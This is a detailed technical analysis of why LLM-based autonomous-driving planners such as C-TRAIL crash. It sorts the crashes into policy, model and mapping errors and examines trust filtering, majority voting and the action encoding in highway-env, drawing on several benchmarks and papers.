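| Merge | 87.1% | 60.2% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Roundabout | 85.2% | 58.7% | 73.6% | 79.8% |
| Intersection | 84.2% | 55.3% | 70.5% | 77.6% |

Removing the prior hurt performance more than any other change in the paper, with a loss of 28.9 percentage points at the intersection. This shows that the language model's recommendations help the search, but not that drawing the prior at random does, because the test removed the votes, the trust weighting and the random draw all at once. Testing a planner that used the mean prior, with no draw, would isolate the effect of the draw. Such a planner might well do better than C-TRAIL, but Cui and colleagues did not report this test.

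The 63.5% on the highway seems too high. Without a prior, C-TRAIL should be close to plain tree search, and Cui and colleagues write that DiLu and two similar planners had two to three times the success rate of plain tree search. Since DiLu succeeded in 73.2% of highway runs, plain tree search should succeed in about 24% to 37%. Either the language model's relations affect the search in a way that the published procedure omits, or plain tree search ran with different settings.

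The update-rate test examines the proposed cause of policy errors more directly. At a rate of 0.9, nearly all of each new prior comes from the latest five replies, so a chance change in the votes immediately changes the search. Highway success fell by 10.1 points, and the average error of the planned path rose by 65%. Too much smoothing also hurt performance, though less. At a rate of 0.1, highway success was 84.5%, and the first replies still made up 39% of the prior at the tenth and last decision, compared with 4% at the normal rate.

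This test also shows that the software carries the old parameters forward. The printed procedure builds the prior from the current votes alone, and if the software did the same, changing the update rate would have had no effect.

In the last column, removing the smoothing altogether was less harmful than an update rate of 0.9 in all four scenarios, although it should have been at least as harmful. Perhaps the third test removed smoothing only from the trust score and not from the votes, as its short description suggests.

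If unstable votes do this much harm, the random draw may do more. When a language model recommends Faster 60% of the time, chance variation across five replies shifts the mean prior for Faster by about 0.15 in either direction. The draw then adds a standard deviation of about 0.25. C-TRAIL smooths out only the variation across replies, which is the smaller source of randomness.

These tests compared success rates and did not count policy errors separately. Model errors, mapping errors and runs that missed the 2-metre threshold without a crash also lower the success rate.

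### When the language model chooses directly

When a planner doesn't use search, a dangerous choice comes directly from the model's reply. Tests that ask questions about images show that a model can understand a scene and still choose the wrong action. In *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark of driving decisions, GPT-4.1 did well on questions about what it saw but still chose wrong actions in tasks about driving efficiently. In navigation tasks, it often chose the right lane without having identified the lane it was in, so a correct action doesn't prove that the model understood the scene.

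*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* tested direct choice with Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, two small models that run on a single graphics card. The prompt contained four numbers: the ego vehicle's speed and the time to collision in the left, centre and right lanes. Its rules were to treat a time to collision below 2 seconds as dangerous, to aim for about 30 m/s where safe, and to change lanes if the car's own lane was dangerous and a neighbouring lane had more than 3 seconds. Each model drove 100 runs per scenario with the same random seeds, and a run succeeded if it ended without a collision.

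| Scenario | Model | Runs without a collision | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 22.3 m/s |
| Highway | Gemma3-12B | 91% | 20.7 m/s |
| Highway, lighter version | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 22.6 m/s |
| Highway, lighter version | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 20.5 m/s |
| Merge | Qwen3-14B | 31% | 25.6 m/s |
| Merge | Gemma3-12B | 75% | 21.4 m/s |

Slow driving contributed a lot to the good results. The speed scale starts at 20 m/s, and Gemma3-12B stayed close to that speed despite the instruction to aim for 30. Neither model changed lanes more than a few times in 100 runs. Other cars pull away from such a slow vehicle, leaving less traffic nearby for it to hit. The study describes this as a weakness of the simulator, and a 94% success rate obtained this way is weak evidence about the model's judgement in traffic.

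Qwen3-14B drove faster in the merge scenario and crashed in 69 of 100 runs. Some of these crashes may not have been policy errors. The study links the difficulty of merging to missing information, such as turn signals and the exact positions of vehicles in each lane, and a crash caused by missing information is a model error. But a planner trained by reinforcement learning in the same study received the same four numbers and avoided a collision in 73% of merge runs, while averaging 27.4 m/s, faster than Qwen3-14B. The four numbers were evidently enough for a much better policy, so a large share of Qwen3-14B's crashes look like policy errors.

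A test on single scenes supports this. In one scene, the ego vehicle was travelling at 22 m/s with 1 second to collision in its own lane and the left lane, and 4 seconds in the right lane. The prompt contained everything needed to make the better choice, and its own rule called for a move to the right. Both models chose SLOWER, which in highway-env's default settings lowers the target speed only to 20 m/s.

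### One prompt, two models

The choice of language model can make a large difference even when the description of the scene is exact. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, put two simulated cars on separate arms of a Y-shaped road that narrows to one lane. Neither car had priority, and neither could steer. A separate copy of the same language model controlled each car's acceleration and received exact figures for both speeds, the distance between the cars and the distance to the merge point. Every simulated second, the model returned a four-second acceleration plan, and the simulator carried out the first second of it.

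The team ran each model ten times from each of 11 starting conditions, using the same prompt. None of the 110 runs with OpenAI's o3 ended in a collision, but 28 (25.5%) of the runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Pairs of human drivers in the original simulator experiment collided in 2.83% of runs. Zero collisions in 110 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, so the results don't show that o3 was safer than the humans. The gap between the two models, however, is far too large to be chance.

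o3, the safer model, was also more cautious. Its average gap at the merge point was 9.28 metres, compared with 3.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.85 for the human drivers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average gap nearly matched the human drivers', but it collided nine times as often.

One difference in the decisions may help explain why. If two cars are due to reach the merge point with the same lead, the faster one starts further back. Human drivers tend to let the slower, nearer car go first. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do the reverse, and o3 showed no clear preference. The analysis left out runs that ended in collisions, so it shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro differed only in runs without collisions.

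This comparison does not isolate the two models' driving ability. *Are base Large Language Models good human driver models?* (Mooi, 2026), the master's thesis behind the study, reports that Mooi chose the parts of the prompt by testing them on a third model, GPT-4.1. Mooi did not tune the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small edits to the prompt greatly changed that model's collision rate, which fell to 14.55% when Mohammad and colleagues removed the instruction to behave like a human and rose to 38.18% when they removed the record of recent speeds and accelerations. (They state that each edited prompt got 55 runs, but o3's rates in these tests include 0.91%, which is one collision in 110 runs and impossible in 55.) All runs used a temperature of 1.0, so the results might differ at a lower setting.

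It is also unclear how many of the 28 collisions were policy errors. Each car had exact data about the current situation but no information about what the other would do next. If both cars accelerated because each plan relied on a wrong prediction that the other would yield, that is a model error. An invalid reply could also contribute to a collision, because the simulator then reused the last valid plan.

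*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same model and changed the advice in its prompt. GPT-4o-mini drove the cars in CARLA, a more realistic simulator, using written descriptions of what each car could detect. In a highway merge without messages between the cars, the collision rate was 100%. After up to 60 practice runs, in which the model reviewed its failures and wrote down lessons, the rate fell to 15%.

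The descriptions were of the same kind before and after practice, so they must have contained enough information to avoid most of the crashes. That suggests policy errors, although some lessons may have been about how the other cars behave, which would improve the planner's model of them rather than its policy. The 15% is an average over three repetitions with a standard deviation of 23 points, and learning could restart up to three times in each repetition if the lessons did not work. When the cars could exchange messages, the untrained versions sometimes received a sensible message and still issued the wrong driving command.

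These models are all old now. *XMind* (2026), for example, uses GPT-6-Astra to drive in highway-env. A newer model may make fewer policy errors, but the Delft results suggest that a prompt that works with one model may not be safe with another.

### Would majority voting help?

To address policy errors, Cui and colleagues propose "ensemble LLM queries with majority voting", but they did not test it. C-TRAIL already implements most of this remedy, and the crash with vehicle 24 happened even though five LLM answers were available.

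A strict majority vote would give the winning action all the weight. In the three-to-two example, Faster would get an average prior of 0.73 instead of 0.47, the same as if all five replies had recommended it. This would remove the near-tie that Cui and colleagues blame for policy errors. But if Faster is the dangerous action, the vote would discard the two replies that recommended braking and turn a close decision into a strong preference for the wrong action.

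Collecting more replies helps only if the model is usually right about the particular scene. Suppose there are two candidate actions and each reply independently recommends the safe one with probability 0.6. A majority of five replies is then right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, going from five replies to 25 lowers the majority's accuracy from 32% to 15%.

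*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small language models on hard science questions and found that voting among a model's replies made the answers worse on most of them. Two easily computed warning signs, the share of replies that agree and the randomness of the model's word choices, did not identify which questions these would be. C-TRAIL's agreement score uses similar measures but applies them to vehicle positions.

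Models that reason at length may be more prone to shared mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of otherwise identical models on and off across five benchmarks and almost 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be the same when reasoning was on. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

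Rewording the prompt may not solve the problem. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work arguing that more varied prompts do not raise the ceiling on majority voting, because the errors stay correlated. An ensemble of different language models might share fewer mistakes. Cui and colleagues' wording would allow for such an ensemble, but they do not say which models it should contain.

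For a given vote split, collecting more votes would not reduce the random variation in C-TRAIL's prior, because the formula uses each action's share of the votes. The parameters therefore have the same sum with 25 replies as with five. A split of 15 to 10 gives the same distribution as a split of three to two, and the minority action still gets the higher prior in about 38% of draws. If C-TRAIL used the vote counts themselves, before any adjustment for trust, that figure would fall to about 15% for the 15-to-10 split. The extra replies would also take time, and calls to the language model already account for 13.4 of the 18 seconds that C-TRAIL needs for a highway decision.

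Estimating the collision risk of an action seems more promising than counting how many replies recommend it. *SafePath* (2025) compared ways of choosing among several acceptable paths and found the lowest collision rates when it picked the path with the lowest expected probability of a collision. Averaging the paths improved accuracy but prevented fewer collisions. *SARAD* (2026) adds a separate, much smaller language model that estimates the chance of a collision for each proposed action. If the estimate is above a threshold, fixed safety rules override the planner. Such a check could have stopped the acceleration towards vehicle 24, however many replies recommended it, if the description given to the checker included that vehicle.

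## When is a collision a model error?

In a model error, the planner works from a wrong or incomplete picture of the traffic, so a dangerous action looks safe. Cui and colleagues attribute about a third of C-TRAIL's failures to such errors, and a larger share at roundabouts. In their example crash, C-TRAIL filtered out the approaching vehicle 840, and the planner judged the lane to be clear.

The language model may not be at fault here. Cui and colleagues do not report what the five replies contained about vehicle 840, and the model may have placed it correctly in most of them. C-TRAIL's trust filter, which is meant to protect the planner from the language model's mistakes, removed the vehicle.

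### Missing, misplaced and mispredicted vehicles

In a model error, the planner's representation of the scene omits a vehicle, puts it in the wrong place, or wrongly predicts what it will do next.

The program that writes the prompt may leave out a vehicle, the language model may omit it from the reply, or the filter may drop it. Cui and colleagues' list of five kinds of incorrect reply includes a missing field but not a missing vehicle. Yet four of their five sample errors give a relation for only one of the two vehicles in the scene, though the samples may have been shortened. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty (2026) found related mistakes in models that work from camera images, which were sometimes wrong about whether an object was present even though the geometry of the scene was clearly visible.

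A misplaced vehicle can be worse than a missing one. Suppose a car is alongside on the left, but the planner places it on the right. The left lane then looks free and the right lane looks occupied, so a planner that needs to swerve will swerve left, toward the car.

The third fault can occur even when every position and speed is correct. In the sample scene, vehicle 712 is 34.1 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 1.19 m/s slower. If both cars hold their speeds, the ego vehicle reaches it after 34.1/1.19, or about 29 seconds. But 712 is also braking at 1.49 m/s². If it keeps braking and the ego vehicle does not react, the time $t$ until they meet satisfies

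$$34.1 = 1.19\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.49)\,t^2$$

which gives about 6 seconds. Both forecasts start from the same accurate measurements, and a planner that relied on the first would see no reason to slow down.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found prediction faults in driving programs that contain no language model. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read from a program's internal activity its prediction of where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, the programs registered the critical vehicle too late. When the team replaced a wrong internal prediction with the correct one, the planned path often became safer. They also used a probe to read the planned path, so the result is evidence that the plans improved but doesn't show that the programs would crash less.

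Newer models that work from images can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *OmniTraffic* (2026), a benchmark of traffic questions, Gemini-3-Pro had to pick the frame that followed two consecutive frames. It tracked one conspicuous vehicle and picked the wrong frame, while Qwen3-VL-235B worked out how the vehicles in several lanes were moving.

### What eight labels leave out

C-TRAIL uses eight relation labels: Ahead, Back, Left, Right, LeftAhead, RightAhead, LeftBack and RightBack. These labels give only direction. In the sample scene, vehicle 992 is RightAhead, and at current speeds the ego vehicle will draw level with it in about two seconds. A car 100 metres farther ahead and pulling away would have the same label.

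The labels also leave out intention and right of way. RightAhead can describe either a car about to merge from a ramp or one that will stay in its lane. At a roundabout, Left can describe either a car already in the ring, which normally has priority, or one waiting to enter. These omissions may explain why success rates in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* averaged 80% on the merge road, compared with 89% on the highway.

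C-TRAIL includes the speeds in the prompt, so the language model can take them into account when it recommends an action. But the relations cannot pass the speeds on to later steps.

Cui and colleagues tested aggressive traffic by making 30% of the other vehicles cut in suddenly at less than 15 metres. C-TRAIL's success rate fell by 8.7 percentage points on the highway and 10.4 at the roundabout, while DiLu's fell by 14.8 and 15.5. They credit C-TRAIL's smaller drop partly to "closing rapidly" relations that warn of a cut-in. That explanation is hard to accept because C-TRAIL's vocabulary contains no such relation, and under its own rules a reply that used one would be incorrect.

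They also write that C-TRAIL had the smallest drop of the planners tested, but GRAD, which uses no language model and no relations of this kind, lost the same 8.7 points on the highway and only 9.9 at the roundabout. GRAD's success rates started at around 30%, so they had less room to fall, but its results show that a small drop is possible without any warning from a language model.

Adding speed to the vocabulary might not be enough. Neither model in Mohammad and colleagues' merging experiment responded to speed differences as human drivers do. The researchers suggest this may be because text is a poor medium for reasoning about distance and relative speed together. However, o3 did show the human pattern once they removed its previous acceleration plan from the prompt. It could evidently use the speeds, but seems to have given the old plan more weight.

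### Agreement is not correctness

Five identical labels get a perfect agreement score even if they are all wrong. The score can also be too low when a vehicle is on the border between two labels. If the votes split three to two, the score is only 0.40, even though both labels are nearly right.

When a car moves from the right-hand lane into the ego vehicle's lane, RightAhead and Ahead describe it about equally well at the halfway point, so the votes are likely to split. The car's score then falls just as it becomes most dangerous, while a distant car that stays in its lane keeps a high score. A filter that drops low-scoring vehicles would therefore tend to drop the ones crossing into the ego vehicle's path. This may be how vehicle 840 disappeared, though the paper does not give the vehicle's votes or score.

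The trust score for the whole decision has a further weakness. C-TRAIL averages the agreement scores of all the vehicles and multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the kinematic check. With that factor at 1, the average can hide a vehicle that the language model cannot locate at all:

| Vehicles in the scene | Votes on the uncertain vehicle | Its score | Average score |
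|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1–1–1–1–1 | −0.28 | 0.87 |

The other vehicles in these examples all have unanimous labels. Trust is 0.89 in ordinary highway driving, so even five different answers about one of ten cars would leave trust at a normal level. The same disagreement about one car also lowers trust less in denser traffic, where misunderstanding a car is likely to matter more.

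The published figures suggest that unanimous mistakes are common. The kinematic factor cannot raise trust, so a trust score of 0.89 requires an average agreement of at least 0.89. A split vote scores at most 0.65 for agreement, so at least 69% of the vehicles must have had unanimous labels. Only 68.4% of the unfiltered labels on the highway were correct. If the trust and accuracy figures come from comparable runs, and half of the split votes had a correct majority, then about 16% of all labels were both unanimous and wrong, which is about half of all errors.

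Tests outside driving show how badly agreement detects such mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models science and trivia questions. They drew 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, and separated the errors it repeated every time from those that varied. One of the error-detection methods they tested used the entropy of the answers, the same measure of scatter that C-TRAIL uses. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The entropy method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors.

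Using scatter among repeated answers to detect errors can do worse than guessing, because answers that repeat the same error have no scatter, while some correct answers have a little. Stronger models may not solve this. As models grew larger, errors that varied became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

A second model is more useful, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. C-TRAIL already has the cars' coordinates, however, and these are a better check on a car's position than a second model's answer.

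### The filtering experiment

Cui and colleagues tested the filter by comparing the language model's relations with relations computed from the vehicles' measured positions. They ran C-TRAIL with no filter, with only the kinematic check, and with both the kinematic check and the agreement score.

| Scenario | Accuracy: no filter | Kinematic only | Both | Success: no filter | Kinematic only | Both |
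|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 68.4% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 74.8% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Merge | 65.1% | 76.3% | 86.8% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| Roundabout | about 61% | 74.8% | 85.7% | about 70% | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| Intersection | 58.7% | 71.5% | 82.4% | 66.2% | 76.1% | 84.2% |
| Average | 63.4% | 75.6% | 86.1% | 70.7% | 79.5% | 86.2% |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages. With both checks, the share of unsuccessful runs fell by more than half, from 29.3% to 13.8%, which is good evidence that the filter helps overall, at least compared with accepting every label.

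The accuracy figures are less informative than they look. A filter does not correct a wrong label but removes it, and the paper does not report how many labels survived. Here are two invented filters that both reach 86% accuracy, starting from 100 labels:

| Filter | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Accuracy | Vehicles left without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 37 | 63% | 0 |
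| Precise | 63 | 10 | 86% | 27 |
| Crude | 31 | 5 | 86% | 64 |

Even the precise filter, which is close to the best case, leaves more than a quarter of the vehicles without a label. If C-TRAIL's filter only removes labels, it must have removed at least 26% of them to raise accuracy from 63.4% to 86.1%. Each removal could produce another case like vehicle 840. Judging the filter would require knowing how many of the vehicles that mattered for a decision kept their labels.

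It is also unclear how the kinematic check improved accuracy by 12 points. Its formula scores only the recommended action, so a reply would get the same score whether it placed vehicle 992 on the right or the left. Perhaps replies with an infeasible action also tend to have worse labels, so rejecting them raises accuracy indirectly. Or perhaps the software compares the labels with the measured positions, although the formula does not.

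In a separate test, Cui and colleagues set the trust in every relation to 1, so C-TRAIL used all the labels at full strength. Success fell from 88.3% to 72.4% on the highway and from 84.2% to 65.7% at the intersection. Average success over the four scenarios was 69.2%, the same as DiLu's. Without the trust weighting, C-TRAIL's five queries and tree search did no better on average than letting a language model choose the action directly.

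(The paper's conclusion gives a loss of "up to 18.5 pp" as evidence that trust matters most in unfamiliar traffic. In the table of results, 18.5 points is the loss at the intersection under the normal settings.)

In the printed procedure, the relations affect the search only through the trust score, and raising that score from its usual 0.89 to 1 should change little. The 16-point loss therefore suggests that the software uses the relations in some way that the procedure omits. It also makes it more likely that the search looks ahead using the filtered picture rather than a full copy of the simulator.

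### Why ask for relations that code can compute?

The sample prompt gives the coordinates of every vehicle. To find where vehicle 992 is, a program only has to subtract the ego vehicle's coordinates:

$$\Delta x = 422.72 - 408.13 = 14.59, \qquad \Delta y = 4.00 - 0.00 = 4.00$$

In this scene, a positive $\Delta x$ means ahead and a positive $\Delta y$ means to the right, so the label is RightAhead. On a curved road, the program has to measure along the lane, which takes more care but is still ordinary geometry. Cui and colleagues must have had such a program, since they used computed relations to grade the language model's answers.

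The sample prompt describes vehicle 992 as "positioned ahead and right of the ego vehicle", and the language model has to turn this into RightAhead. An accuracy of 63.4% is surprisingly low for such a task. Some of the errors may depend on where the line between Right and RightAhead is drawn, and a reply that names the two vehicles in the wrong order may also count as wrong. The prompts for other scenarios may be less explicit than the sample.

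Requesting the relations may still be useful, because writing down where the other cars are may help the language model choose a better action, much as step-by-step reasoning does. Even then, C-TRAIL could discard the model's labels and use computed ones in the rest of the system. Cui and colleagues did not report a run with computed relations, which would show how much of the remaining failure rate comes from bad labels.

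Other traffic agents built on language models make similar mistakes. In *MACRO-LLM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a platoon of eight vehicles in a single lane. Each agent observed only its own vehicle and its immediate neighbours, yet agents occasionally confused the vehicle in front with the one behind. This can reverse an agent's response, since it should brake when the gap in front shrinks but not when the gap behind does. Agents also mixed up which vehicle a proposal was for, or lost track of which vehicle they controlled. The paper does not report how often these errors occurred.

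Chen and colleagues responded with worked examples, a fixed message format and a reminder of the agent's name in every prompt. They also moved calculations that needed no judgement into ordinary code. One of their experiments shows how much such code can help. The vehicles were supposed to stay 20 metres apart, and the table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in that distance with GPT-4o:

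| What each agent received | Error in the gap |
|---|---|
| Its own and its neighbours' states | 3.9 m |
| The states of all vehicles | 3.1 m |
| Its own and its neighbours' states, plus computed summaries | 1.2 m |

A program summarized the other vehicles' states as averages and spreads, calculated separately for the vehicles ahead and behind. These summaries reduced the error far more than raw data about every vehicle did. Even with a complete description in the prompt, therefore, the language model may not represent the traffic well.

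Clearer wording may not be enough either. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a test of language models in games described as text, found that models reversed up and down, misaligned rows and columns, and treated distant objects as neighbours. It proposes giving each object explicit coordinates and stating positions in sentences, but C-TRAIL's sample prompt already does both.

A language model's common sense would be more useful for predicting what cannot be determined from coordinates, such as whether a driver on a ramp is likely to force their way in. C-TRAIL's eight labels cannot express that kind of prediction.

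### Stricter thresholds

For model errors, Cui and colleagues propose "conservative trust thresholds with rule-based fallback", which they did not test. With a higher threshold, C-TRAIL requires more agreement before relying on a relation. Whether this makes the car safer depends on what the planner does with a vehicle that falls below the threshold.

If the planner drops the vehicle, a higher threshold makes the problem worse. A threshold of 0.3 on the agreement score keeps a vehicle with a three-to-two vote. A threshold of 0.5 removes it, and 0.7 also removes a vehicle with a four-to-one vote. Vehicle 840 failed the existing filter, so a stricter one would have removed it too.

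The published equations would not drop a vehicle with zero trust. They shrink only its relation label, and its measured position, speed, acceleration, heading and lane still contribute to the summary of the scene. That is the right approach, but it does not fit Cui and colleagues' account of the crash, in which the lane seemed clear. Either the software removes such vehicles, or the network that builds the summary has learned to give little weight to a vehicle without a label.

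A stricter threshold would make sense if the planner treated every uncertain vehicle as present. It could keep the vehicle at its measured position and use disagreement only as a reason to leave more room. If the votes were split between Ahead and RightAhead, for example, the planner could treat both lanes as occupied until the next decision. In dense traffic, however, such a planner might hardly ever change lanes. This drawback would be harder to see in highway-env, because slow, passive driving produces few collisions there.

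C-TRAIL currently falls back on tree search without the language model's advice, rather than on a set of rules. Plain tree search did badly when tested on its own, so raising the threshold without changing the fallback would leave more decisions to a much weaker planner.

Rules for braking and keeping distance would probably do better, provided they use the measured positions of all vehicles. A rule that uses the filtered data cannot brake for a vehicle the filter has removed. The average trust score is also a poor trigger, because one car with a low score hardly changes it. The lowest score among nearby vehicles would be a better trigger, as would a time to collision computed directly from the measurements.

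Even a rule with perfect measurements has to make some prediction. Suppose the fallback brakes when the time to collision, calculated from current speeds, drops below 2 seconds. In the vehicle 712 example, that would happen after about 4.3 seconds. Because the planner decides once per second, it would start braking at 5 seconds, with 9.5 metres between the two cars' positions and a closing speed of 8.6 m/s. A rule that took 712's braking into account would react much earlier. A higher trust threshold would make no difference here, because the label Ahead is correct throughout.

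## When is a collision a mapping error?

A collision is a mapping error when the planner chose the right action but the simulator carried out a different one. Cui and colleagues give an example in which the language model correctly recommended "turn left" but the simulator executed IDLE, so the car kept its lane and target speed. They attribute about a fifth of C-TRAIL's failures to mapping errors. They do not publish the model's reply or the command that reached the simulator, or explain at what step "turn left" became IDLE.

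In C-TRAIL, the executed action can differ from the recommended one without any fault in translation. The five replies only supply votes for the prior, and the tree search selects the action. If every reply recommends turning left but IDLE gets the most visits, executing IDLE is correct. If the car then crashes, that is a policy error, because the search selected a bad action. Cui and colleagues define mapping errors by comparing the language model's intent with the simulator's action, so they may have counted some of these crashes as mapping errors.

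### From a word to the front wheels

In highway-env, software turns the model's reply into an action label, the label into a number, and the number into a target lane or speed, which the controllers then track. According to the simulator's documentation and code, a left turn can become IDLE at several of these steps. Cui and colleagues did not report the cause of their case, so these are only possible explanations.

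Inconsistent spelling can stop the parser from matching a reply to the right label. The C-TRAIL paper writes the same action as Turn_left in its definitions, Turn-Left in the prompt and LANE_LEFT in the table of settings. Suppose the parser accepts only Turn_left and treats everything else as IDLE. Five replies recommending Turn-Left would then count as five votes for IDLE and give it a mean prior of 73%. If the parser discarded the replies instead, all five actions would have an equal prior of 20%. Someone would probably notice an error that affected every left turn, but an occasional variant, such as "Turn left" with a space, could go unnoticed for much longer.

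A parser can also map a numeric reply to the wrong action. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* prompts the model to respond with only a number from 0 to 4. If the model replied "There is 1 car ahead, so 4" anyway, a parser that takes the first digit would send 1 (IDLE) instead of 4 (SLOWER).

The meaning of a number also depends on the scenario. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action* contains separate tables for the full set of commands and for a set that controls only speed:

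| Number | Full set | Speed-only set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | LANE_LEFT | SLOWER |
| 1 | IDLE | IDLE |
| 2 | LANE_RIGHT | FASTER |
| 3 | FASTER | no entry |
| 4 | SLOWER | no entry |

The default intersection uses the speed-only set. Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching it at 4.5 m/s, and a planner that uses the full numbering sends 2 to move right and leave room for another car. highway-env interprets 2 as FASTER and raises the target speed to 9 m/s. It gives no warning, because 0 and 2 are valid in both sets but have different meanings. If the planner had tried to brake, it would have sent 4, which is not in the speed-only set, and the program would have stopped with an error.

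This mix-up would change LANE_LEFT to SLOWER, not IDLE. The result would be IDLE only if the planner's own software looked up the name LANE_LEFT, found that the speed-only set lacks it, and substituted IDLE.

Cui and colleagues' case may well have happened at an intersection, since it is the last of four pictured scenes and the paper usually lists the intersection last. "Turn left" is ambiguous there because the ego vehicle's default route is already a left turn, which the simulator steers automatically. A language model could reasonably take the Turn-Left action to mean the turn at the intersection, but the matching command in highway-env only moves the car one lane to the left.

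The paper lists the same five actions for every scenario, so Cui and colleagues may have switched lane commands on at the intersection. With the default road layout, this would make no difference. In the Farama Foundation's code each approach has a single lane, so a command to move left has nowhere to send the car. (The paper gives the intersection two lanes, which may mean one in each direction.)

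### Commands that do nothing

A car at the edge of any road also stays in its lane if the planner commands a lane change off the road. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, taking an unavailable action is equivalent to taking IDLE. For a lane change to the left, the controller code subtracts one from the target lane number, then limits the result to lanes that exist. A car in lane 0 gets a target of −1, which the limit changes back to 0. The run continues, and the planner gets no message that its command had no effect.

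The Turn-Left in the C-TRAIL paper's sample reply may be an example of this, since the ego vehicle already seems to be in the leftmost lane. One second of IDLE would do no harm, because vehicle 712 is 34 metres ahead. But the next prompt would be much the same, and the model might well recommend Turn-Left again. If 712 kept braking, the ego vehicle would hit it after about six seconds, by which time six commands would have been ignored.

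Whether a crash is a mapping error is debatable if the planner tried to move into a lane that does not exist. The definition requires the intended action to be right, and this one was not. The planner's picture of the road was wrong, so the crash fits better under model errors. A clearer mapping error would be a sensible command to move into an existing lane that fails because it came slightly too early. This could happen because highway-env also ignores a lane change if the car cannot reach the neighbouring lane from its current position.

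Speed commands also have limits. The lowest target speed on the default highway is 20 m/s, and vehicle 992 in the sample scene is travelling at 17.25 m/s. If the ego vehicle were behind it at 20 m/s, SLOWER would leave the target at 20 m/s, and the gap would shrink by 2.75 metres every second. The software would have matched the planner's decision to brake with the right action, but the simulator has no command for braking below 20 m/s.

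Some programs may pass action names to the simulated vehicle instead of numbers. Highway-env's function for predicting a car's path does this with a list of actions. The code compares each name with FASTER, SLOWER, LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT, and if none matches, the car continues as if the action were IDLE. The comparison is case-sensitive, so "Slower" would not brake the car. If a search used this function to look ahead with the spellings from C-TRAIL's prompt, all five actions would appear to have the same outcome. The final command might still reach the simulator correctly, but the naming fault would have caused a model error by making the forecasts behind that command wrong.

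Steering is the last step, and it leaves less room for confusion. IDLE keeps the target lane rather than the current one, so an IDLE sent halfway through a lane change completes the change. This will seldom affect a planner that decides once per second, because at highway speed the car is within about a metre of the centre of its new lane one second after a lane command. But if a planner decides several times per second, it could choose IDLE to keep the car in its current lane and the car would still move into the next one.

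An IDLE in the record of a run can therefore be either a failed command or a deliberate choice. The small models in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* often chose to idle or slow down.

### Malformed replies and well-formed mistakes

Cui and colleagues list five ways a language model's reply can be malformed. The last column gives a likely result of each if the parser accepts the reply.

| Fault | Sample | Likely result |
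|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Turn-Left, without the heading "Action:" | The parser finds no action |
| Invalid action | Move-Straight | The parser guesses or falls back on a default |
| Reversed vehicles | (992, 659, RightAhead) | The planner's picture of the traffic is wrong |
| Invalid relation | TopLeft | The vehicle has no usable label |
| Two actions | Turn-Left, Faster | The parser keeps one of the two |

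A format check can catch all five faults without any information about the traffic. Even the reversed pair can be caught using only the ego vehicle's number, 659. The two faults in the relations would lead to model errors if they went undetected, while the other three could lead to mapping errors.

Malformed replies can be common and still do little damage. In *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents that drive around a simulated city, the software rejected about 21% of the actions that Claude models requested. Most of the rejected actions had an unnecessary location field or an invented action name, and the models corrected them within a few attempts.

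A format check cannot catch a valid action that is wrong for the situation. If the planner should turn left but outputs a correctly formatted Turn-Right, the reply passes the check.

Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to Nav2*, measured both kinds of fault in a system for warehouse robots. An operator writes an instruction, such as to go to waypoint 6 via Zone B without using Zone A. A language model converts it into a structured set of destinations and rules, and a conventional program checks the result before the robot acts on it. The team deliberately introduced 37 faults, including broken formatting, values out of range and contradictory rules, and the system rejected all of them. They then gave four small models 150 instructions each:

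| Model | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Rejected by the checker | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 23 | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 15 | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 1 | 2.1% |

(The rows for the Qwen models do not add up to 150 because those models declined a few instructions themselves.) Six of the 40 wrong but accepted results left out a no-go zone or a rule about keeping away from people, and the robot would have had no indication that anything was missing.

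The checker became less useful as the models improved. With Llama 3.1-8B, it rejected 23 results and missed 20 wrong ones, so it stopped about half of the bad results. With Qwen3-8B, it rejected one and missed seven. Better models produced fewer malformed results and fewer well-formed but wrong ones. The malformed results almost disappeared, so most of the remaining mistakes were well formed.

If an operator asked for a zone to be both open and closed, the model sometimes dropped one of the two demands. The checker then received a consistent set of rules, so it had no contradiction to flag.

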